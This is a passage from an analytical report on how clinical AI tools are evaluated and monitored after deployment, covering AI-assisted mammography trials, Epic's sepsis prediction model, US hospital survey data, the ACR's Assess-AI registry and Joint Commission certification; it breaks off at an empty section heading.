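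In ordinary screening, where cancer is rare, this shift would probably be smaller. The hospital radiologists who first read these mammograms, years earlier, caught only 61% of the cancers and raised false alarms in 2% of healthy women. The study radiologists were much more willing to suspect cancer, probably because they realised how common it was in the set. With AI they still found more cancers than the original readers, so the experiment doesn't show that AI makes screening worse. It does show that radiologists will drop a correct suspicion when the software disagrees, mostly when the signs are subtle.

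### When one reader remains

If software misleads one of two readers, the other may still object. MASAI's method removes that protection when the software gives a cancer a low score, because that score might reassure the first radiologist and also means that no second radiologist reads the mammogram.

*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* (Larsen, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how often this might happen. The researchers ran MASAI's version of Transpara on 117,709 old mammograms from Norway. Of the cancers that double reading had found, 87% scored 10 and 13% scored lower.

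Suppose that 100 women have visible cancers and the software underrates 13 of the cancers. Suppose also that each radiologist would miss 25% of these cancers, independently of the other. The table shows how many of the underrated cancers go unseen, both in this case and if the software gets worse and underrates 40. The last row assumes that a low score makes the radiologist miss 55%, roughly how often the very experienced group went wrong in Dratsch's experiment.

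| | Missed if AI underrates 13 | Missed if AI underrates 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Two readers | 1 | 2–3 |
| One reader, unaffected by the score | 3 | 10 |
| One reader, reassured by the score | 7 | 22 |

While the software works well, removing the second reader means missing two to six more cancers per 100, which a gain in detection like MASAI's would easily offset. If the software deteriorates, about eight to 20 more are missed. The table somewhat overstates the benefit of double reading, because radiologists tend to miss the same difficult cancers. But it shows how a trial can produce good results even if a single reader is a weak safeguard against software failure.

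The remaining reader also finds it harder to stay alert. In the Norwegian data, double reading found a cancer in one mammogram in 160 overall, but in only one in 1,100 of those scoring 1 to 9. The low-prevalence effect suggests that radiologists who can see a low score will miss more of the few cancers in those mammograms. They should miss fewer when they see a high score, which may partly explain why MASAI found more cancers. The trial's overall totals don't show how well lone readers did with the low-scoring mammograms. A hospital could get some idea by counting, for those mammograms alone, the cancers its lone readers find and the interval cancers that follow.

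### New versions, other women and other readers

MASAI tested version 1.7 of the software. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, more than a year before Gommers and colleagues published the interval cancer results. When Larsen's team ran both versions on the same mammograms, the new one gave a score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers found at screening, up from 87.1%, so more cancers should go to two readers. However, 11 cancers that scored 10 on the old version scored lower on the new one, including three that both original radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. The new version also gave a 10 to 31.4% of the healthy women whom radiologists had recalled, up from 25.2%, so false alarms might rise.

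The new version did no better overall on interval cancers, with about 45% scoring 10 with each version. On balance it looks better than the old one, and demanding another trial of 100,000 women for every update would be unreasonable. But nobody can tell from old mammograms how radiologists will react to the new scores.

The same version can also behave differently in a new place. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports on Google's software in the NHS. The software did well on 115,973 stored mammograms, but when the researchers ran it live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the data differed enough that the threshold needed resetting. With a method like MASAI's, such a difference would change how many women get a second reader without anyone deciding that it should.

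MASAI covered one country, one AI product and one type of mammography machine, and the researchers collected no information on race or ethnicity. The Google study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, which is mildly reassuring, but it tested a different product. The screening interval also matters, because the UK invites women every three years and Sweden every two, so a missed cancer has longer to grow in the UK before the next screening.

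Less specialised readers are a bigger worry. MASAI's radiologists had moderate to high experience, and Dratsch's least experienced group was the most swayed by wrong suggestions. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* found a similar pattern in brain scans, though with only nine readers. When the AI falsely marked an aneurysm, the share of readings rated unremarkable fell from 63% to 23% among inexperienced readers and didn't change among very experienced ones. A country that adopts AI because it has few breast specialists may therefore get a weaker check than Sweden did. Even in Sweden, radiologists who train after the change will read fewer mammograms and have less practice at judging them without an AI score.

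### EDITH and routine use in Europe

The UK's EDITH trial (Early Detection using Information Technology in Health) should answer some of these questions. It launched in November 2026 with £10 million in funding and plans to include nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The first women had been due to join in May, according to the trial's register entry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025). In *'Real potential but not a quick fix'*, the Royal College of Radiologists welcomed the trial but warned that it won't meet the immediate need for more radiologists.

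About 30 centres will each use one AI product, chosen at random. BBC's *Major breast cancer screening AI trial to begin* reported that there would be five products. On any clinic day, a centre will use one of three methods: two people read each mammogram, as they do now; AI replaces the second reader; or AI scores the mammogram beforehand and determines whether one or two people read it. When AI replaces the second reader, the human reads first, which should keep the two judgements more independent. If the human and the AI disagree about recalling the woman, a third expert or a panel decides.

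Each AI method succeeds only if it finds at least one more cancer per 1,000 women than double reading and leads to no more than two extra recalls per 1,000. Interval cancers are only a secondary outcome, and the main analysis will come before the researchers have counted them. If recruitment ends in November 2028 as planned, three years of follow-up would run until late 2031. The NHS could therefore face pressure to adopt AI before it has the interval cancer results, which are the best test of whether removing a reader did harm.

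Many Swedish regions had begun using AI-supported screening by the time the final MASAI results came out, Lång said in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. They must have based that decision on only the earlier findings about detection and workload. Lång called it "a rather low bar to get started", since it mainly means connecting the software to existing IT systems.

Results from routine use elsewhere look good. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 screens with AI, while false alarms fell and radiologists' reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of 463,094 women, detection was 6.7 per 1,000 with AI and 5.7 without, and recall rates were similar. Neither study randomised women, so differences between the women or the radiologists may explain part of the gains.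 Other countries are moving more slowly. Ireland's health service was still "exploring" AI for breast screening in October 2026, according to The Irish Times' *AI being examined for use in State’s breast cancer screening* (2026).

### What to measure after adoption

Lång wants continuous monitoring wherever health services introduce AI, because its effects may differ between regions and change over time. The interval cancer rate is already a key indicator of screening quality, as *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* notes, but using it to detect changes is slow and requires data on many women. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 20% rise from MASAI's rate of 1.55 per 1,000, a programme would need to screen about 280,000 women before the rise and 280,000 after it, then wait two years for the cancers to appear. Norway's national programme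 screens about 250,000 women a year. Detecting a doubling would take only about 15,000 women in each period, but the same two-year wait.

A sudden change in recall rates or in the share of mammograms with high scores could reveal a problem with the software or the machines within weeks. Changes in detection rates take longer to detect. Reliably detecting a fall from 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, the rate with AI in MASAI, to 5.0, the rate without it, would require screening about 46,000 women in each period. Before switching to a new version of the software, a programme can also test it on stored mammograms from women whose later diagnoses are known, as Larsen's team did.

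None of these measures shows directly whether the remaining reader is still looking carefully. EDITH may help, because its researchers will record how readers' performance varies with experience, time on task and the number of mammograms in a batch. They also aim to design a monitoring system for national use. Hospitals could keep the second reader for a random 5% of low-scoring mammograms. In a programme the size of Norway's, that would be about 11,000 mammograms a year, but only about ten would have visible cancers, too few to tell a reader who catches three-quarters from one who catches half. Hospitals would learn more by slipping old mammograms with known cancers, which the software had scored low, into readers' usual work, much as Evans and colleagues did with ordinary cancer cases at an American hospital.

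## A sepsis alert and hospitals' own testing

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want to know which patients are about to develop it. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a tool for predicting sepsis before anyone outside the company that made it had published a large test of the tool. Swedish regions, by contrast, had early results from a large randomised trial before they adopted AI for breast screening.

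### How the model spread and what Michigan found

Epic Systems, which sells electronic patient record software, released the Epic Sepsis Model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic developed the model with data from more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, and 56% of US hospitals and health systems used the company's record software. The model runs inside that software, so hospitals that already used Epic didn't have to connect another company's product. Every 15 minutes it gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, and staff get an alert when the score passes a threshold.

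In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital, 7% of which involved sepsis. Its area under the curve (AUC) was 0.63. This means that the model would score a random stay with sepsis higher than a random stay without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

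The AUC measures how well a model ranks patients, regardless of the alert threshold. The alerts staff receive depend on both the ranking and the threshold. At the threshold the researchers tested, the model flagged 18% of all stays but only 33% of those with sepsis. In 1,000 stays, that would mean about 180 with alerts, including 23 with sepsis, and another 47 sepsis cases with no alert. Staff would have to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

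Doctors who answered the alerts would have noticed the false alarms, but they were much less likely to notice the missed cases, because a doctor who diagnoses sepsis without an alert has no particular reason to ask why there wasn't one.

The AUC was substantially worse than the one Epic had reported, partly because Epic had defined sepsis differently, using billing codes. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, but that billing codes alone were imprecise and not clinically meaningful. A billing code can show that a patient had sepsis at some point in the stay, but a warning is useful only if it comes early enough to act on.

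### The revised model

Epic released a second version in 2022. One suspected fault of the original was that it used antibiotic orders to predict sepsis. A doctor who has ordered antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a score that rises afterwards adds little to what the doctor knows. The new version addressed such problems and lets each hospital adjust the model using data from its own past patients. Wong led the first evaluation of the new version across multiple health systems, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026), which covers 227,091 patient encounters at four systems.

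The new version outperformed the original at all four health systems, with AUCs of 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the original on the same patients. With thresholds set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, 13% to 26% of the patients the new version flagged had sepsis, compared with 7% to 14% of those the original flagged. The new version performed nearly as well when Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before a doctor had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

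At Michigan, the new model would flag about 19% of encounters and catch 60% of sepsis cases. The original flagged about as many and caught 33%. The comparison is rough because the two studies selected patients differently. The new model's scores are also unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis during that time. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as missed lowers the share caught to 42%. But many of them were probably ill enough for a doctor to notice without an alert.

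Staff would still deal with many false alarms. Only one in 21 to 35 scores above the threshold came within 12 hours of sepsis. This looks much worse than the 13% to 26% because the model scores patients so often that someone who stays above the threshold for a day produces 96 high scores. Hospitals can silence repeat alerts for, say, eight hours after the first. This reduces interruptions but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. Nurses who repeatedly find nothing wrong may start to dismiss alerts too quickly, and a better model would then help less than its AUC suggests. The evaluation did not measure whether the alerts saved lives.

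By August 2025, four years after the Michigan study and three after Epic released a new version, more than 100 organisations were still using the original, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new one. The original's results varied widely between hospitals, so some organisations that kept it may have tested it and found that it worked well enough on their patients.

### Why accuracy differs between hospitals

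Outside tests of the original model produced AUCs from 0.47 (slightly worse than guessing) to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026). Some of that range comes from how researchers scored the model. But the revised model's performance also varied across health systems when Wong and colleagues used the same methods everywhere and every system had adjusted the model to its own patients.

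| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The model did best where a larger share of sepsis cases began in the emergency department. Someone who arrives with pneumonia and a high fever is fairly easy to tell apart from someone with a broken ankle. Sepsis that develops on a ward is harder to predict, because many other patients there also have abnormal blood tests and unstable blood pressure. Michigan and Oregon contributed only large academic hospitals, which treat more of these complicated patients.

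Thresholds also don't carry over from one hospital to another. Michigan would have caught well under 60% of its sepsis cases if it had used MetroHealth's threshold of 35, and Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given MetroHealth's staff many more alerts.

Even if a model recognises sepsis equally well everywhere, a larger share of its alerts will be false where sepsis is rarer. Suppose it catches 60% of cases and wrongly flags 10% of other patients. In a hospital where 7% of patients have sepsis, 31% of the patients it flags will have it, compared with 11% in a hospital where 2% do. Staff at the second hospital might reasonably conclude that the tool doesn't work, although its error rates are the same at both.

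Hospital routines also affect how well the model works. If a hospital is slow to run blood counts, the model has less data in the first hour. Nurses may record vital signs every hour in one hospital and every four hours in another, where the model may detect a patient's decline much later.

### How drift arises

All of these differences can also arise within one hospital over time. It might open a cancer centre, buy new laboratory equipment or change when doctors order cultures. The model then receives different data, or the same data mean something different, and its accuracy drifts. The original sepsis model was at some risk of this from the start, because the data used to develop it were at least three years old when Epic released it.

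A tool's accuracy can also fluctuate without a lasting decline. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, a review from October 2026, describes a COVID-19 diagnostic tool whose AUC was about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 within that period. A hospital that tested the tool only once could have gotten a result near either end of that range.

An alert can change the results used to judge it. If a doctor responds to an alert by ordering a culture and antibiotics, the standard definition that Wong and colleagues used counts those orders as evidence of a suspected infection. The patient is then more likely to count as a sepsis case, which makes the model look more accurate than it is. If early treatment instead prevents sepsis, a useful alert looks like a false alarm. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new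 model was introduced, which suggests that neither effect was large there.

Detecting drift takes time. *Validation is not enough* (July 2026) notes that a hospital may need days or weeks to establish who had sepsis, because it has to wait for billing codes or chart reviews. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 60% to 50% in the share of cases the alert catches, a hospital would also need about 385 sepsis cases from before the fall and 385 from after it. Michigan recorded 1,345 cases in four months, so it would need about five weeks of data from each period. A hospital with a tenth as many patients would need almost a year from each.

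Hospitals can see some warning signs sooner by tracking how often alerts fire, how much data is missing and how long staff take to respond, none of which requires knowing who had sepsis. If alerts double in a week, something has changed, but it may only be a bad flu season, so someone has to investigate. A model with a steady alert rate may still be inaccurate, because it could be flagging the same number of patients but the wrong ones.

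### How many hospitals test their tools

The best figures come from a yearly survey by the American Hospital Association. *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed answers from 2,425 hospitals in 2023. Of these, 65% used predictive models, which estimate things such as a patient's risk of sepsis or of missing an appointment. Among the hospitals that used them, 61% had tested models for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had tested models for bias, meaning worse performance for some groups of patients.

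*Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025) gives the US government's figures from the same survey and adds another year. The share of hospitals using predictive models rose from 66% to 71%. The table shows how many of the hospitals using them did each kind of testing.

| Hospitals using predictive models | 2023 | 2024 |
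|---|---|---|
| Tested all or most for accuracy | 63% | 71% |
| Tested some or few for accuracy | 17% | 11% |
| Tested all or most for bias | 44% | 57% |
| Tested some or few for bias | 29% | 17% |
| Monitored all or most after launch | not asked | 58% |
| Monitored some or few after launch | not asked | 20% |

The share of hospitals testing their models for accuracy rose from 63% to 71% on a like-for-like basis. Comparing the 61% in the first study with the 82% that the government reports for 2024 would exaggerate the improvement, because the 82% includes hospitals that tested only a few of their models, whereas the 61% appears to count only those that tested all or most. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of hospitals monitored their models after launch in 2024, but this seems to count only those that monitored all or most of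 them. Including hospitals that monitored some or few raises the share to 79%.

Testing therefore became more common as adoption grew, which is evidence against the idea that wider use reduces scrutiny. The share of all hospitals that used predictive models without testing most of them for accuracy fell from about 24% to 21%. However, this change covers only one year, and the averages don't show that the gap between hospitals is growing.

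| Tested all or most models for accuracy | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% |
| Independent hospitals | 44% | 41% |
| Hospitals with the market-leading record system | 69% | 80% |
| Hospitals with other record systems | 53% | 52% |
| Critical access hospitals (small and remote) | 59% | 59% |
| All other hospitals | 63% | 74% |

Nearly all the improvement came from hospitals that were already ahead. The fall in the testing rate among independent hospitals is small enough to be due to chance. But their use of predictive models grew faster than their testing. The share using models rose from 31% to 37%, and the share of all independent hospitals using models without testing most of them rose from about 17% to 22%. In multi-hospital systems, that second share fell from about 28% to 21%.

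Money and expertise probably explain much of the gap. Nong and colleagues found more testing at hospitals with high operating margins and at those that developed their own models. A hospital that can build a model already employs people who know how to test one. But in 2024, 80% of hospitals that used models got at least some of them from the company that supplies their record system.

These figures don't cover AI scribes or other tools that generate text. Becker's Hospital Review's *Half of US hospitals to adopt generative AI by end of 2025* reports that hospitals with the strongest practices for evaluating AI tended to adopt generative AI more cautiously, so the early adopters may have included many hospitals that were less prepared to test it. The American Hospital Association (2026) is asking about AI again in this year's survey, which should show whether testing has kept up since 2024.

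### What "evaluated" can hide

Hospitals answering the survey report what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". They don't have to say when they did the evaluation, how many patients it covered or what they did with the result. A hospital could truthfully count its sepsis model as evaluated if it tested the model once in 2019, found an AUC of 0.63 and kept using it.

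The question also includes the words "or health system," so a small community hospital can answer yes if its system ran the test at a large academic hospital 50 miles away. That may partly explain why hospitals in multi-hospital systems answer yes more often than independent ones. Because the sepsis model's results depended so much on the kind of hospital, a test at the academic hospital might be a poor guide to how well a model works for the community hospital's patients.

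If hospitals give answers such as "most" when asked how many of their models they have tested, the number of untested models can grow without the answer changing. A hospital that has tested eight of its ten models has two untested. If it later has 50 models and has tested 30, it can still answer "most", but 20 are untested.

In 2024, 15% of hospitals said they didn't know whether they had tested their models for accuracy, 21% didn't know about testing for bias, and 18% didn't know about monitoring after launch. Only about 3% said they had tested none for accuracy. The survey goes to the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually its chief information officer. A clinical department may have tested models without telling that person, but if they don't know, it seems unlikely that anyone is keeping track of all the hospital's models. About three-quarters of hospitals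 said that several people or groups were accountable for evaluation. This could mean that the models are checked thoroughly, or that each person or group assumes another is doing it.

About half of the hospitals invited to take part in 2024 responded. Chang and colleagues weighted the answers to account for differences in size, location and similar characteristics, but weighting can't correct the results if hospitals that are proud of their AI governance were more willing to respond.

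### The review of 12 deployments

*AI Deployment Ends Clinician Safety Oversight* (Yesil, November 2026) reviews 12 studies of clinical AI in use. Nearly all had involved clinicians during development and testing, but none reported a formal way for clinicians to keep overseeing the tool after launch. Yesil concludes that monitoring after launch was "entirely absent" and that human oversight "vanishes the moment the software goes live".

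Those conclusions go further than the finding. A study may not mention oversight because the hospital has none, but it may also leave it out because it is about accuracy or was finished soon after launch. Yesil doesn't name the review, so it's hard to check whether its authors asked the hospitals. None of the 12 studies described formal oversight, but even if they were a random sample, up to about a quarter of all such studies could plausibly describe it.

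In the hospital survey, 79% of hospitals using predictive models said they did at least some monitoring after launch. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because an analyst can track a model's accuracy every month without involving any clinicians, and a hospital could count that as monitoring. The survey also relies on self-reports, so the share of hospitals whose monitoring would catch a failing tool is probably lower than 79%.

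Some checks on live tools have also been published. *Translating Real-World Safety and Implementation Gaps* describes how an NHS trust studied cases where clinicians and AI disagreed while it was introducing the AI to detect fractures. The trust then used the problems it found, including gaps in monitoring, to write a checklist for future projects. Wong and colleagues collected their data after the new sepsis model went live. But both are research projects, and a hospital that publishes its checks is likely to be more careful than most.

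*Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* covers 25 reviews, which consistently recommend monitoring after launch but contain little evidence from mature monitoring systems in routine care. The reviews also show little agreement on what to measure or how bad a result should be before a hospital acts. Published accounts of continuing oversight therefore appear to be rare, but it is not known how rare the oversight itself is. Hospitals could answer much of this question by publishing the date and result of each tool's latest test.

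### What testing 50 tools would take

The federal survey didn't ask about staff or costs, so an estimate has to rely on assumptions. Suppose that once a year, for each tool, clinicians review 400 patient charts at ten minutes each and an analyst spends 40 hours preparing the data and comparing the results. Suppose someone also spends two hours a month checking alert rates and missing data. That comes to about 131 hours a year per tool. For 50 tools, it is about 6,500 hours, or the work of 3.6 full-time staff at 1,800 hours each. At $100 an hour including overheads, this would cost about $650,000 a year.

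The chart review is the most uncertain part. For some tools, such as a model that predicts missed appointments, the record already contains the answer and nobody has to read a chart. If all 50 tools were like that, fewer than two staff could do the work. A sepsis tool is much harder to check. A hospital needs around 100 sepsis cases to measure the share the tool catches to within about ten percentage points. At the 4.1% rate among the Michigan patients in the 2026 evaluation, finding 100 cases would mean reviewing about 2,400 charts, which would take 400 hours. If every tool needed that much review, the hospital would need 13 staff.

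Wong and colleagues avoided this work by having a computer identify sepsis from test results and treatment orders, though doctors reading the charts would sometimes have reached a different conclusion. Most hospitals would probably have to make the same compromise. They could also test high-risk tools more often than scheduling software, but they would have to repeat some tests after software updates.

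The more tools a hospital uses, the more testing it has to do. On the middle estimate, a team of two could keep up with about 27 tools. If the hospital adds more without hiring, it has to test each one less often or less thoroughly, though it might still give the same survey answer.

A small independent hospital with five tools would need only about 650 hours a year, roughly a third of a full-time job, but it might struggle to find someone who can do the statistics and is willing to work part-time. It would also wait a long time for enough cases. Joining an accreditation scheme or pooling results in a registry could spread the analyst's work over many hospitals. The small hospital would still need to check some of its own patients, since a model that does well on the pooled figures can do badly on its wards.

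## Shared monitoring through accreditation and a radiology registry

Few hospitals have the staff to keep testing every AI tool they use, so two US organisations are trying to share the work. The American College of Radiology (ACR), the professional body for US radiologists, runs a registry called Assess-AI that pools data on how AI performs on real scans. The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, has started certifying how they manage AI.

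### How Assess-AI works

The college launched the registry in November 2024 (ACR, 2024). ACR reports that the registry now covers 12 uses of AI, most of them for urgent findings such as bleeding in the brain, a blood clot in the lungs or a broken neck.

A hospital that uses AI to look for bleeding on head scans, for example, installs a program that collects the AI's result, the radiologist's written report, basic facts about the patient, and technical details such as the scanner model. According to ACR, sites should send data for all eligible patients, and the program replaces patients' identifiers with codes that only the hospital can trace back to them.

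The college then has to work out what the radiologist concluded. ACR's *Assess-AI FAQs* explain that the college uses a large language model to identify findings in each report, such as whether the radiologist reported a bleed. If the model's output matches the imaging AI's result, the case counts as agreement. The college calls this output "surrogate ground truth" because no radiologist has checked it and language models make mistakes.

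Every month the hospital can compare each tool's agreement rate with the national rate. According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), written by three people involved in running the programmes, staff can then check whether agreement fell after a change of scanner or software version. They can also open each disagreement, compare the report and the AI's output alongside the scan, and decide which was correct.

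A hospital that differs from the national rate may not have a problem. The comparison chart shows a 95% confidence interval around that rate, according to Stjepanovic (2025), in *Assess-AI Report User Guide*. If the college calculates the interval in the usual way from 100,000 scans with 94% agreement, it extends only 0.15 percentage points either side. A hospital with 250 scans a month could be 3 percentage points above or below 94% by chance, so about nine in ten such hospitals would fall outside the interval even if nothing were wrong.

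The college doesn't seem to have published how many sites take part. It has published a paper on the registry's technical design, but apparently no findings about how well any product performs or any fault the registry uncovered. Coombs and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which agreement dips after a scanner upgrade.

### When agreement looks like accuracy

Comparing AI output with the radiologist's report takes little extra work, because the radiologist writes the report anyway. Five radiology societies accept the comparison as a "surrogate for model accuracy" in *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, since hospitals can't measure accuracy directly in real time. But the comparison works only if radiologists reach their own conclusions, and Dratsch's mammography experiment showed how easily a wrong AI suggestion can sway them.

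Suppose software reads 1,000 head scans and gets 60 wrong. Suppose also that radiologists are always right when they judge for themselves, and that the language model never misreads a report.

| Per 1,000 scans | AI errors | Errors the radiologist accepts | Disagreements | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists judge independently | 60 | 0 | 60 | 94% |
| Radiologists accept half of the AI's errors | 60 | 30 | 30 | 97% |
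| Same, after the AI gets worse | 120 | 60 | 60 | 94% |

When radiologists start deferring to the software, agreement rises from 94% to 97%. The software hasn't changed and 30 patients now have a wrong report, yet the higher figure looks like an improvement. If the software then makes twice as many errors, agreement drops back to 94%. A hospital that compared only the start and the end would see no change, although 60 reports are now wrong.

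Comparing agreement rates across hospitals may not reveal whether radiologists are deferring to the AI. If they defer equally everywhere, no hospital stands out, and if they don't, the hospital where they defer most gets the highest rate and so the best score. An agreement rate well above that of other hospitals using the same product may mean the software works well there, but it should also prompt questions about whether the radiologists are deferring to it.

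A high rate of agreement between software and radiologists can also hide missed cases of a rare condition. If 2% of scans show the condition, software that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect radiologist 98% of the time. To notice the missed cases, a hospital would have to look separately at the scans where the radiologist found the condition.

Some warning signs don't depend on the radiologist. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues simulated a system that tracks image quality and the pattern of the AI's results, as well as agreement between the AI and radiologists. They concluded that it could give early warning of problems. A sudden jump in flagged scans would show up even if radiologists accepted every flag. But if half of the 60 extra errors in the table were missed bleeds and half were false alarms, the number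 of flagged scans wouldn't change.

Reviewing disagreements can't find the AI errors that radiologists accepted, because in those cases the radiologist and the AI agree. Somebody would have to reread a sample of the scans on which they agreed, without seeing the AI's result or the first report. Distinguishing the second row of the table from the third would require rereading about 650 scans from each period. That is a lot for one hospital, but 65 hospitals could do it with ten scans each per period. A registry is well placed to organise this, although Assess-AI doesn't appear to do so.

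### From self-declaration to inspection in radiology

The college also runs ARCH-AI, a recognition programme it started in mid-2024. To qualify, a radiology facility declares that it has a group overseeing AI, keeps a list of its tools and monitors how they perform. It must also have a documented process for local experts to test each tool on local data, according to ACR's *ARCH-AI Site Attestation Information*. Coombs and colleagues describe the criteria as "intentionally not prescriptive".

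So far, 22 health systems with 965 facilities have joined and more than 50 other systems are in the pipeline, according to Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI*. ACR's *ARCH-AI* lists taking part in the Assess-AI registry as one of its criteria, but that doesn't mean all 965 facilities already send data to it.

On 1 December 2026 the college announced a full accreditation programme, starting with ten pilot sites in early 2027. According to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility AI Accreditation Program* (2026), it will assess areas including local testing, staff training and continuous monitoring, and will cover some software that the FDA doesn't regulate. The programme builds on standards the college approved earlier in the year. Facilities should also define "stop rules" for their tools under these standards, according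 to the college's announcement as carried by The ICE Community. The programme could be a real advance on ARCH-AI if assessors ask for test results and check that someone has acted on bad ones.

### What the Joint Commission asks of hospitals

The Joint Commission's scheme reaches well beyond radiology. In June 2025 it announced a partnership with the Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a nonprofit whose members include hospitals and technology companies. The partners aimed to spread good practice to more than 80% of US healthcare organisations, according to Joint Commission (2025). That September they issued *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare (RUAIH)*, by the Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI. It covers clinical tools, AI scribes and administrative software such as scheduling and billing. They ask hospitals to:

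- set policies for AI, put someone with technical expertise in charge and keep the hospital's board informed
- protect patients' privacy, and tell patients when AI directly affects their care
- encrypt patient data and limit by contract what outside companies may do with it
- monitor tools after launch, checking those that inform clinical decisions more often
- report AI safety problems confidentially to an independent organisation
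- assess each tool's risks and biases, including how it performs on the hospital's own patients
- train staff to use each tool and explain its limits.

All of this is voluntary. Hospitals can report safety problems through existing channels, and they gained another in August 2026, when ECRI, a US patient safety organisation, opened its reporting network to AI errors (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*). Such reports could help hospitals recognise a fault that other hospitals have already encountered. But clinicians cannot report errors they do not notice, so a low number of reports is no evidence that a tool is safe.

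The Joint Commission launched a voluntary certification in June 2026, days after CHAI released detailed playbooks for putting the guidance into practice. Any healthcare organisation may apply, even if the Joint Commission doesn't accredit it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. The certification covers how an organisation manages AI, not the individual products it uses.

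Hackensack Meridian Health (2026), a New Jersey hospital network, announced in July that it was the first health system to earn the certificate. It appears to be the only holder named publicly so far, and the Joint Commission doesn't seem to have published a total. The scheme is six months old, so the lack of other known holders isn't yet a sign that hospitals are uninterested.

### Paperwork or measurement

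A hospital could meet many of these requests by producing documents. The guidance sets no minimum number of patients for a test, no fixed interval between checks and no accuracy level below which a hospital must switch a tool off. A hospital could therefore have a committee, a dashboard and a training course and still use a sepsis model that misses two-thirds of cases.

The best answer to this objection is how assessors work. In Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), Joel Klein, Hackensack Meridian's chief digital and information officer, described the inspection. The assessor picked a tool from the hospital's list and asked to see everything about it, including the contract and the data the hospital had used to evaluate it. The assessor then asked staff whether and how they used it. An emergency nurse said she and her colleagues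 treated the AI's output as one more piece of information, like a white blood cell count.

This is a much tougher test than filling in the national hospital survey, but an assessor who examines only a few tools can easily miss the neglected ones. If a hospital has 50 tools and has never tested ten of them, an assessor who picks one at random has a 20% chance of finding an untested tool. With three picks, the chance is about 50%. The assessor can't pick a tool that isn't on the list. Asking staff which AI they use before showing them the list would help find those tools.

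Good management also matters in ways that accuracy figures don't measure. When a hospital finds a problem through monitoring, someone needs the authority to stop the tool's use, and without a list of its tools the hospital may not know which wards are affected. Even so, patients can't learn from a certificate how often a hospital's AI is wrong or how often its doctors notice the errors.

### The burden on small hospitals

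Small hospitals may struggle to find staff for local testing. A 2024 review, *Implementing AI in Hospitals to Achieve a Learning Health System*, cites radiology guidance that evaluation may be feasible only for larger institutions with informatics experience. If certification becomes a mark of quality, patients may assume that a small hospital without it is careless when it is only short of staff.

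In *Can certification help solve healthcare's AI governance gap?* (Olsen, 2026), Joint Commission leaders told Healthcare Dive that they had designed the certification for small rural clinics as well as major health systems. Under the guidance, hospitals can match their checks to the risk, use their existing quality committees and get help with monitoring from the companies that sell the tools. Getting help from the seller saves the most work but provides the weakest check, because the company judges its own product, as Epic did with its sepsis model. The first certificate went to a large network, so it is not evidence that a small hospital can meet the requirements.

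Assess-AI looks more affordable. Fees range from $1,500 for the smallest sites to $12,500 for the largest, plus $500 for sites new to the college's registries. If a small hospital ran 3,000 head scans a year through its software and 6% produced disagreements, it would have 180 to review. At five minutes each, that would take 15 hours, compared with the earlier estimate of about 131 hours a year to test one tool fully. The hospital would also have to connect its systems to the registry, and would still need another way to check its sepsis model and AI scribe.

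### Industry influence and federal criticism

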